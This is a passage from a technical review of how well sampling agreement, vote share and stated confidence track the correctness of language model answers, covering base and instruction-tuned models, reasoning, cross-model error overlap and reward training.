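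After Zhuang and colleagues calibrated scores on individual responses, the score of the best of 16 candidates was still overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of generator and verifier. This overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs they examined. It also made automatic acceptance of answers less reliable. When they selected the best of 16 responses, thresholds meant to keep errors below 5% for individual responses exceeded that error rate in 44 of 67 combinations.

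Their remedy is to calibrate on the responses the system actually returns. For best-of-N, they predict correctness from the winning score, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates. The average helps because a high score among many low ones suggests a hard question. They tested this approach and its equivalents for other selection and routing rules in 184 settings. Confidence had ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it, and this range narrowed to between 2.7 points below and 2.1 points above. On datasets not used for calibration, confidence still exceeded accuracy by up to 6.1 points.

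### The cost of repeated sampling

The computation needed for sampling grows in proportion to the number of responses. At 5,284 tokens each, ten responses from Qwen3-14B take about 53,000 tokens and 40 take about 211,000. Reducing the standard deviation of the vote share to 0.05 at p = 0.6 takes 96 responses, or more than half a million tokens for one question. Generating responses in parallel saves time but not computation. Responses are also getting longer. *OckBench* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the output of reasoning models grows about fivefold each year.

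*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that accuracy in modern models levels off after a few sampled responses and sometimes declines with more, and it recommends keeping self-consistency for difficult problems. The number of responses used to estimate confidence should be chosen separately, because the winning answer can be clear long before its share of the vote is precise. If an answer has a marginal probability of 0.9, a few responses will usually identify it, but even with ten, its share has a standard deviation of 0.095.

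Calibration over many questions requires less precision. In the tests on activation oracles, 10 samples gave most of the benefit of 20 for ECE and AUROC, which agrees with the 10% penalty calculated above for calibrated marginals. Ten responses still take ten times as much compute as one, which is the reason for trying to use a single pass to predict the result of sampling.

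## When agreement among samples should match accuracy, and why reasoning upsets it

The sampling procedure itself does not make correct answers more frequent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two contrasting examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong, so low agreement accompanied low accuracy. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so a wrong answer received at least half the votes.

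Wang and colleagues expected correct arguments to reach the same answer and mistaken ones to reach different answers. That may explain why the most common answer is often right, but not why answers with a 70% share should be right 70% of the time. Wrong answers also agree more often when a model reasons. Althoubi measured the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong responses to the same question give the same wrong answer, in two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks. Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The increase could partly reflect which questions are left, since reasoning leaves fewer questions wrong and these may be unusual. But when the comparison was limited to questions on which both modes made at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine cases with enough such questions.

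Nakkiran and colleagues give a better reason to expect frequency to match accuracy, based on how base models learn. Their argument also implies when the two should not match.

### Calibration as a by-product of predicting text

Training a base model lowers its *log loss*, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model cannot tell a certain group of questions apart, and one answer is right for 60% of them and another for the rest. If the model gives the first answer probability q, its average loss is

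−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6. The model does best by giving each answer as often as that answer is right, although nobody trained it to be calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues apply a simple version of this argument to text as a whole. They consider all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the total probability of these strings under the model differs from their total in the training text, then multiplying all their probabilities by one factor, and rescaling the rest, would lower the loss. The two totals must therefore match when the model is at a local minimum of the loss.

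Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to answers. Their collapsing function sorts responses into answer classes, and the probability of each class is the marginal answer probability p(a|x). The confidence on a question is the probability c of the most likely class, and the outcome is whether that class is correct. They therefore compare confidence with the accuracy of the plurality answer.

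Now take all the questions on which the leading answer has probability c, and suppose it is right on a fraction s of them. One could try to improve the model by multiplying the probability of every response that gives the leading answer by e^τ, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average log loss would change by

ΔL(τ) = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − s·τ

The slope of this function at τ = 0 is c − s. Because the function is convex, some value of τ lowers the loss if and only if c and s differ. With c = 0.7 and s = 0.6, the best factor is 0.643, which lowers the leading answer's probability to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

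Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of sorting responses into classes, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its loss. Similarly, if the best correction would lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error must be small. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) had established such bounds for predictions with two outcomes.

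### Which corrections a model can learn

The theorem does not establish whether real models have reached a state where no correction helps. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every correction that is easy for it to learn. This assumption is modest because it allows the model to be far from the lowest possible loss. A related theorem partly supports it by showing that training a somewhat larger network leaves nothing for a small added network to improve.

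Ordinary practice also supports this assumption. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Image classifier developers care more about the error rate and often continue training after the loss has started to rise, which may be why some of the classifiers in Guo and colleagues' study were so overconfident. The assumption also requires test questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

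It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model cannot rescale finished responses, because it only controls the probability of the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction above amounts to

new probability of a token ∝ old probability · [1 + (e^τ − 1)·g]

where g is the probability that the response will end on the leading answer if that token comes next. With e^τ = 0.643, a token that commits the response to the leading answer has its probability multiplied by 0.643, and a token that rules the answer out keeps a factor of 1. A token that leaves the chance at 0.7 gets a factor of 0.75.

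When the reply to "What is the capital of France?" is one word, the first token decides the answer and g is easy to work out. In a long trace, most early tokens hardly affect the final answer, so they all get about the same factor, and rescaling cancels it. The correction has to act where the reasoning shifts towards or away from the leading answer, and the model would have to detect those shifts long before the answer appears.

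Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make the correction if the values of g are available, and they conjecture that training will find the correction in such cases. To test this idea, they replace the condition that g is available with a simpler one, that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This condition doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so one can check it without an answer key.

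| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The leading answer's probability is calibrated if and only if no reweighting of that answer lowers the loss | Proved |
| Base models have already made the corrections that are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The correction is easy if the model can predict its own answer distribution before writing | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit suffices once g is known |

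### What the theory predicts for reasoning and for reward training

Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, since they can usually predict which answers they are likely to give. Reasoning undermines this because a model typically cannot predict its final answer to, for example, a hard mathematics problem until it has done the work, so it has no easy way to correct how often it gives each answer.

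This condition can hold to a degree. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a reasoning model's internal activity could predict, before the first token of the trace, whether the model would call a tool, with more than 90% accuracy. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found signs, within the first few tokens of a solution, of whether it would be correct. The second signal is close to what the correction needs. But both papers concern a yes-or-no outcome, which is much easier to predict than how often a model will reach each of many possible numbers.

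Training on rewards also removes the log loss, the other reason to expect agreement to match accuracy. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each correct response on the questions where one answer is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always giving the more likely answer, so its responses agree completely while only 60% are right. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, still uses log loss and may preserve calibration. Training on human preferences and RLVR give no such reason to expect calibration.

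In both cases the theory removes a reason to expect calibration, but the model may still be calibrated. The theory also does not predict whether confidence will be too high or too low.

### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets of open-ended questions: GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that earlier GPT models found difficult. They gave the models five worked examples in each prompt and asked for a word or number, a full sentence, or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. They measured miscalibration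 with a smoothed form of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Step-by-step reasoning made calibration much worse on both mathematics datasets. The table gives the errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

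| Parameters | Base, number only | Base, full sentence | Base, step by step | Instruction-tuned, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The first three columns use the same weights on the same problems, so the increase comes from the change in prompt. Instruction tuning is a second departure from the theory's conditions and should have harmed calibration further, but the last column shows that the tuned models had lower errors than the base models when both reasoned.

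Across all the evaluations, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. To see which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. When answering in sentences, the base and supervised versions were much better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits the theory well, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its data as well as its loss. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is broader than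 the Mistral result supports, since supervised fine-tuning is such a procedure too.

Another experiment tested the condition directly. Nakkiran and colleagues took five Qwen2.5 base models and, for each style of response, recorded the final answers to GSM8K questions in 50 samples. They then trained a small adapter to produce those answers immediately from the question. An adapter of this kind, called a LoRA, adds a few trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured how far the adapter was from reproducing the model's answer distribution:

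gap = (adapter's average log loss on the model's answers) − (entropy of the model's answers)

The gap is zero if the adapter has learned the distribution exactly. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors occurred with step-by-step reasoning, and in the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

This correlation comes from only 15 combinations of model and style, and most of it reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers, which could have other causes. The small model answering in sentences is more informative because it did not reason, yet it failed to predict its own answers and was miscalibrated. That single case is suggestive, but a stronger test would make the distribution easier or harder to predict without changing the style of response.

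### Why base models that reason are underconfident

In base models, the vote share after reasoning was too low, even though a single trace strongly inflates the answer-token probability. On GSM8K, the plurality answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak plurality. Sampling error cannot be the cause, because the winning answer's share is on average higher than its marginal probability.

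A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. About 60% of its traces then reach the correct answer, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If the slips happen at different places and lead to different numbers, no wrong answer comes close, and a vote finds the correct one almost every time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on that reliability. If the most frequent of m answers leads the next by γ, a vote over K responses returns it with probability at least

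1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2)

Suppose a model chooses among five answers, and the most likely has probability 0.6 and the next 0.2. The lower bound on the probability that a vote picks the most likely answer is then about 93% with 50 responses and 99.9% with 100. More sampling makes the vote more reliable, but the leading answer's share of the responses stays near 0.6.

Even a narrow majority can justify high confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers choosing between two options, each independently right with probability 0.7. If they split 8 to 6, the majority has 57% of the votes but is right with probability 0.845. The calculation assumes that each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, which is not true of a language model.

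A vote share of 0.6 can therefore reflect either random slips or a lack of knowledge. Slips lower the share without changing which answer leads. If the model does not know the answer, as with obscure trivia, the leading answer may be wrong, and in a calibrated model it is wrong on 40% of such questions.

Base models may be especially prone to slips in long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models continue encyclopedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability over the next token, rose as the text grew longer, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. This is probably because each generated token becomes part of the input, so one odd choice makes further odd choices more likely. Larger models were only slightly better than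 smaller ones on prose, but the improvement was greater on code.

If reasoning traces drift in the same way, the drift would scatter the answers and weaken the plurality. Cao and colleagues did not study reasoning, so this is a hypothesis. They found the drift hard to correct because lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises the log loss. They prove that it can be corrected without raising the log loss if one can predict, for each candidate token, how uncertain the rest of the text will be.

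### Why instruction-tuned models err in both directions

With step-by-step reasoning, instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Research on combining forecasts suggests how both can happen. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the average of several calibrated forecasts is underconfident, and more so the more they disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes the same effect in the averaged predictions of several neural networks. The marginal answer probability is also an average, taken over traces. But the probability after each trace is usually too high, so the average stays overconfident unless the traces disagree enough to offset this.

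The collision index makes the balance easier to calculate. If the marginal probability of every answer is calibrated, then over many questions the accuracy of single responses equals the rate at which two responses to the same question agree. (In the A/B/C example, both are 0.455.) If a fraction s of the responses to a question are correct and C is the collision index, two responses agree with probability

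s² + (1 − s)²·C

| Correct responses (s) | Collision index (C) | Two responses agree | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | Underconfident |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | Overconfident |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | More overconfident |

The same model can therefore be underconfident on a dataset of mostly easy questions and overconfident on one with many hard questions. This would explain the difference between GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. Althoubi's finding would also matter for calibration, because reasoning that concentrates errors on fewer answers raises agreement without raising accuracy. Base models were underconfident on both datasets, as expected if their wrong answers are more scattered. Nakkiran and colleagues did not report collision rates, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

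### The same vote share for two events

Nakkiran and colleagues compare the vote share with the accuracy of the plurality answer, and so conclude that base models are underconfident when they reason. A comparison with single responses can reverse that conclusion. In the table, the leading answer has a marginal probability of 0.6 on every question. In the first row, two other answers have 0.2 each, and all three probabilities are calibrated. In the second row, the leading answer is always correct.

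| | Plurality answer is correct | A fresh response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated marginals, as in direct answers | 60% | 44% |
| Correct answer always leads, as in reasoning with random slips | 100% | 60% |

The first row follows the A/B/C example, where the score suited only the plurality answer. In the second row, 0.6 is exactly right for a fresh response but 40 percentage points too low for the plurality answer. The score therefore works for a developer who samples many traces only to estimate how often one response will be right, but it is underconfident for a developer who returns the plurality answer.

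The second developer could rescale the score using questions with known answers. But for an instruction-tuned model, a curve fitted on GSM8K would raise vote shares on OpenMathInstruct-2, where they are already too high.

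## How well agreement among traces predicts correctness in practice

Early tests of agreement as a confidence score were encouraging. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) sampled 40 responses per question at a temperature of 0.4, using nine datasets of word problems, multi-step factual questions, planning and relational reasoning. Besides the vote share, it tested the winning answer's lead, which is its share minus the runner-up's. A vote of 45% to 40% gives a lead of 0.05, while 45% to 10% gives 0.35. The table shows average Brier scores.

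| Model | Vote share | Winner's lead | Best other signal tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.179 (P(True)) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.324 (token probability) |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.384 (token probability) |

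Three to five responses were enough for a useful score, and the gains levelled off after 15 to 20. Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered the Brier score in every model except LLaMA-7B. Lyu and colleagues conclude that explanations improve calibration, but explanations also made the models more accurate, and the Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1. They took the most frequent answer to each question and plotted accuracy against frequency in 30 bins. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models. For o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, although it answered only 42.7% of the questions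 correctly. All four models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. However, the study counted different wordings of the same answer as separate answers, which lowers the measured frequency and may have hidden some overconfidence.

Later results were less favourable. Welch and colleagues found in vision-language experiments that vote share was usually the best-calibrated confidence signal after reasoning, but was still poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it overestimated accuracy in many instruction-tuned models.

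### Ding's audit of the GPT-4.1 models

Ding analysed 265,000 responses that 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without a step-by-step prompt, or mini against GPT-4.1. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Half the results came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The students' questions overlapped, so on average 2.5 students sampled each question under a given condition.

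To measure how well vote share ranks questions, Ding used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they have the same order. The correlation between vote share and a correct plurality answer was between 0.20 and 0.59. If no scores are tied, one can convert such a correlation ρ to an AUROC using the accuracy s:

AUROC = ½ + ρ / (2√(3s(1 − s)))

The lowest correlation (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest (mini on AIME) corresponds to about 0.87. Ties would lower both figures slightly.

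These are the results on GPQA:

| | Mean vote share | Plurality answer correct | Correlation | ECE | Questions with a vote share of at least 80% | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

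GPT-4.1's traces agreed with each other the most, but its answers were no more accurate than mini's. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA questions and was wrong on 48% of those. Its ECE equals the difference between its mean vote share and its accuracy (0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41), so it was overconfident across the whole range.

Step-by-step prompting lowered mini's ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. Nearly all of this improvement came from more accurate answers, because mini's mean vote share hardly changed. The size of the gain in plurality accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 13.2 percentage points. Reasoning usually raises the answer-token probability, but it did not raise the vote share here.

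The data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with known versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 responses each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher mean vote share, 0.89 against 0.82. Its ECE was also higher, 0.41 against 0.34, but that difference could easily be chance in a test this small. The models date from April 2025, several generations ago, and have no reasoning training.

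### Tests on newer models

Ding also tested three Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, with ten responses to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest mean vote share (0.94) and the worst ECE (0.35). The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate (63% against 58%), and its vote share correlated more strongly with correctness (0.74 against 0.44). The difference in accuracy amounts to two or three answers.

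On an easier test, agreement was much more reliable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five responses from each of eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer five times on 93% of the questions. Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic, with the wrong answer typically chosen all five times. But voting corrected 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first responses, so this description fits the errors that remain after voting better than errors in general. About ten plurality answers were wrong. Even if all of them were unanimous, GPT-5's unanimous answers were right about 99% of the time.

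Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and on calculations from financial tables. They mostly measured agreement across altered versions of a question, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered options, rather than across repeated traces. They report that 60% of wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and that in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

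Consistent answers accounted for 60% of the errors because they made up 90% of all answers. Their error rate was only 5.8%, compared with 33.7% for the rest, so consistency separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

The table compares accuracy at high agreement in these studies.

| Model and questions | Criterion for high agreement | Share of answers that meet it | Accuracy of those answers |
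|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 responses | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA (Ding) | At least 80% of 10 responses | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang and colleagues) | Consistency of at least 0.8 across versions | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-5, law school test (Ku) | 5 of 5 responses | 93% | About 99% or more |

The differences in criteria are too small to explain a range from 52% to 99%. The models' traces agreed nearly as often on hard questions as on easy ones, so a high vote share is weak evidence that an answer is correct unless we know roughly how well the model does on questions of that kind.

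### Why traces agree on wrong answers

Traces tend to make the same mistake when a model has learned something false, and may also do so when it is more likely to produce a particular wrong argument than the right one. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, meaning that the top answer had a vote share of at least 80% and at most 30% of responses were correct. These errors recurred across different students' prompts, so sampling noise cannot explain them. Ding points out that some of these questions are ambiguous or may have a wrong answer key. On AIME, by contrast, wrong answers were often scattered over many numbers.

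*MortarBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong, and a Gemini model 10.7 times. The paper attributes most errors to false beliefs, but repeated failure would also occur if some questions were harder than others, even if the model guessed afresh each time. Establishing a false belief requires showing that the model repeats the same wrong answer.

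Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with up to ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and architectures. Part of the overlap must come from the questions, since exam writers make some wrong options tempting.

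Ding made a stricter comparison that accounts for how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with an expected five or so. For Opus 4.7 the overlap was six of 12, which is not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were all wrong on the same six of the 46 questions in this comparison, which could indicate a shared misconception or a faulty answer key.

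On multiple-choice questions, traces can also agree because the model prefers certain option positions. If a model tends to choose C when it is unsure, its traces will agree regardless of what option C contains. Ding tested this by asking 48 GPQA questions in their original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 responses each time. GPT-4.1-mini's plurality answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever answer was in that position.

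Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though the confidence intervals overlap. A fixed preference for some letters would not by itself explain this drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order and random shuffling should leave them roughly even. The drop may be due to chance, or the model may have seen the questions and their original answer letters in training.

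Ku found that shuffling the options of the 1,037 law school questions changed the accuracy of the leading reasoning models by at most 0.3 percentage points. These models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so a preference for certain positions could have affected few answers. Position is likely to matter more on questions where the model is guessing.

A third cause is a sharpened output distribution. Training on rewards or human preferences can make a model give its preferred answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding suggests this as a reason for GPT-4.1's high agreement, but the evidence is circumstantial because GPT-4.1 differs from mini in size as well as in training.

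### Recalibrating the vote share

If agreement consistently exceeds accuracy, one can group questions with known answers by vote share and replace each share with the accuracy of its group. GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA with a vote share of at least 0.8 would then get a confidence of 0.52. About 100 such questions per group are enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within ten percentage points.

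*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* points out that more sampling cannot replace labelled data, because only labels can show how often the most common answer is wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts confidence scores without labels by fitting them to the model's self-consistency. Self-consistency tracked accuracy across the paper's 36 combinations of model and dataset, but where it is higher than accuracy, the fitted scores will be too high as well.

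Recalibration also fails when accuracy does not rise with agreement. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 responses from two small instruction-tuned models for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

| Vote share of the plurality answer | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Llama-3-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
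| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Llama, the corrected score would be about 0.3 at every level of agreement, so it would be calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Llama's single responses were right 27.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so agreement among them could reflect little knowledge. For Qwen, only the group with the highest agreement differs clearly from the rest.

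A correction learned on one model or subject may not suit another. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals, including agreement, to Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3. Its ECE there was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted to Olmo itself, although most such transfers preserved the ranking of answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate among consistent answers on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field.

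### Agreement across models and across modes

Asking a second model is another possible remedy, though shared errors make it less effective. In a hypothetical example, two models are each right on 80% of multiple-choice questions with four options. If their errors are independent and fall on random options, both are right 64% of the time and they agree on a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.98. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the rate Kim and colleagues found, they are both right on 72% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 7.2%, which lowers the probability to 0.91. That is still higher than 0.80, but assuming independence would predict only about a fifth of the errors that occur among agreed answers.

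The overlap in errors between current models can be large. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with the 45 expected if their errors were independent.

A check that uses less computation compares a model's answers with and without reasoning. In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) generate one answer in each mode. If the answers match, the method returns that answer; otherwise, the model sees both and reasons again. "Calibration" in the title refers to correcting answers, and the method produces no confidence score. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 82.1% to 87.6%, compared with 84.6% for a vote over three reasoned responses.

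For confidence, the important quantity is how often two matching answers are wrong. Wu and colleagues report error rates that appear to measure this for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, as a share of all outputs. On MATH-500, the rate was 3.7% when they paired one answer from each mode and 5.2% when they paired two reasoned answers. On AIME, the corresponding rates were 1.25% and 1.67%, a difference of one output in 240.

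Less frequent agreement could explain at least part of the reduction. The model solved 23% of the AIME problems without reasoning and 48% with it, so the two modes must often have disagreed even when the reasoned answer was right. A fair test would compare accuracy among the matching answers alone. The idea has some support from Althoubi, who found that wrong answers coincide less often with reasoning off. But both modes use the same weights, so an error stored in them can affect both answers.

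### Conditions for using agreement

Agreement predicts correctness best when vote shares vary widely across questions. If nearly every question has a vote share close to 1, the score cannot separate the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and recalibration cannot fix this. A developer can check for this problem without labels by plotting the vote shares. With labels, the plot can also show whether accuracy rises with vote share.

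A large set of possible answers helps too. For each model and prompt that Ding tested, vote share predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA. One reason is that lucky guesses are common when there are only four options, and a lucky guess looks like any other guess. Althoubi calculates the resulting limit. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random among m options. Its accuracy is then s = k + (1 − k)/m. A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one but could only rank lucky guesses at random, so

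highest possible AUROC = k/s + ½ · (1 − k)/(m·s)

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA questions. By this formula, it knew 18% of the answers, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605. With a thousand possible answers, lucky guesses are rare and the limit is close to 1. A model can still be poorly calibrated when there are many possible answers. On AIME, GPT-4.1 had a mean vote share of 0.46 but was right on only 17% of problems, and its ECE was 0.30.

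Agreement can help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, even if the vote shares are far from the true probabilities. With eight responses per question, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on MATH-500, and 0.805 on Althoubi's four other benchmarks. With reasoning off, the figures were 0.952 and 0.869. A developer can use such a ranking to decide which answers a person should check first. In the finance tests, checking only the 10% of answers with low consistency would have caught 40% of the errors.

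Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored GPT-4.1 responses, Ding stopped once the votes had settled, which took an average of 19.8 responses instead of 50 and left the vote's error rate unchanged at 60.3%. The rule saves computation even when the answer is wrong, because it only predicts which answer will win the vote.

Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that starts with a cheap model and passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive one. Its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, compared with 34% for passing on questions at random. GPT-4.1-mini alone scored 40%. The system did worse because it passed the questions with low agreement to GPT-4.1, which was more consistent than mini but no more accurate.

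## Calibration of models trained to reason by reinforcement learning

RLVR rewards only correct final answers, so it does not directly reward a model for expressing doubt. Some researchers have nevertheless found that reasoning-trained models state their confidence more accurately than instruction-tuned ones, while others have found them badly overconfident. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different confidence signals and compared them with different things.

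### What a reward for correctness leaves out

In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question. The update then depends on each response's *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong response is −0.38. Training makes the tokens of the correct response more likely and those of the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are all zero. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore learns nothing from that question.

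A stated confidence does not affect the reward. A correct response that ends with "Confidence: 95%" earns 1, and so does the same response with "40%". For a given trace and answer, the updates therefore do not, on average, push the stated confidence towards any particular number. However, guessing earns more than admitting ignorance, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of RLVR, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration needs its own training.

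The reward also favours concentrating probability on one final answer, because always giving the answer most likely to be right earns the most. An optimal model can still spread its probability over many traces that lead to that answer, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

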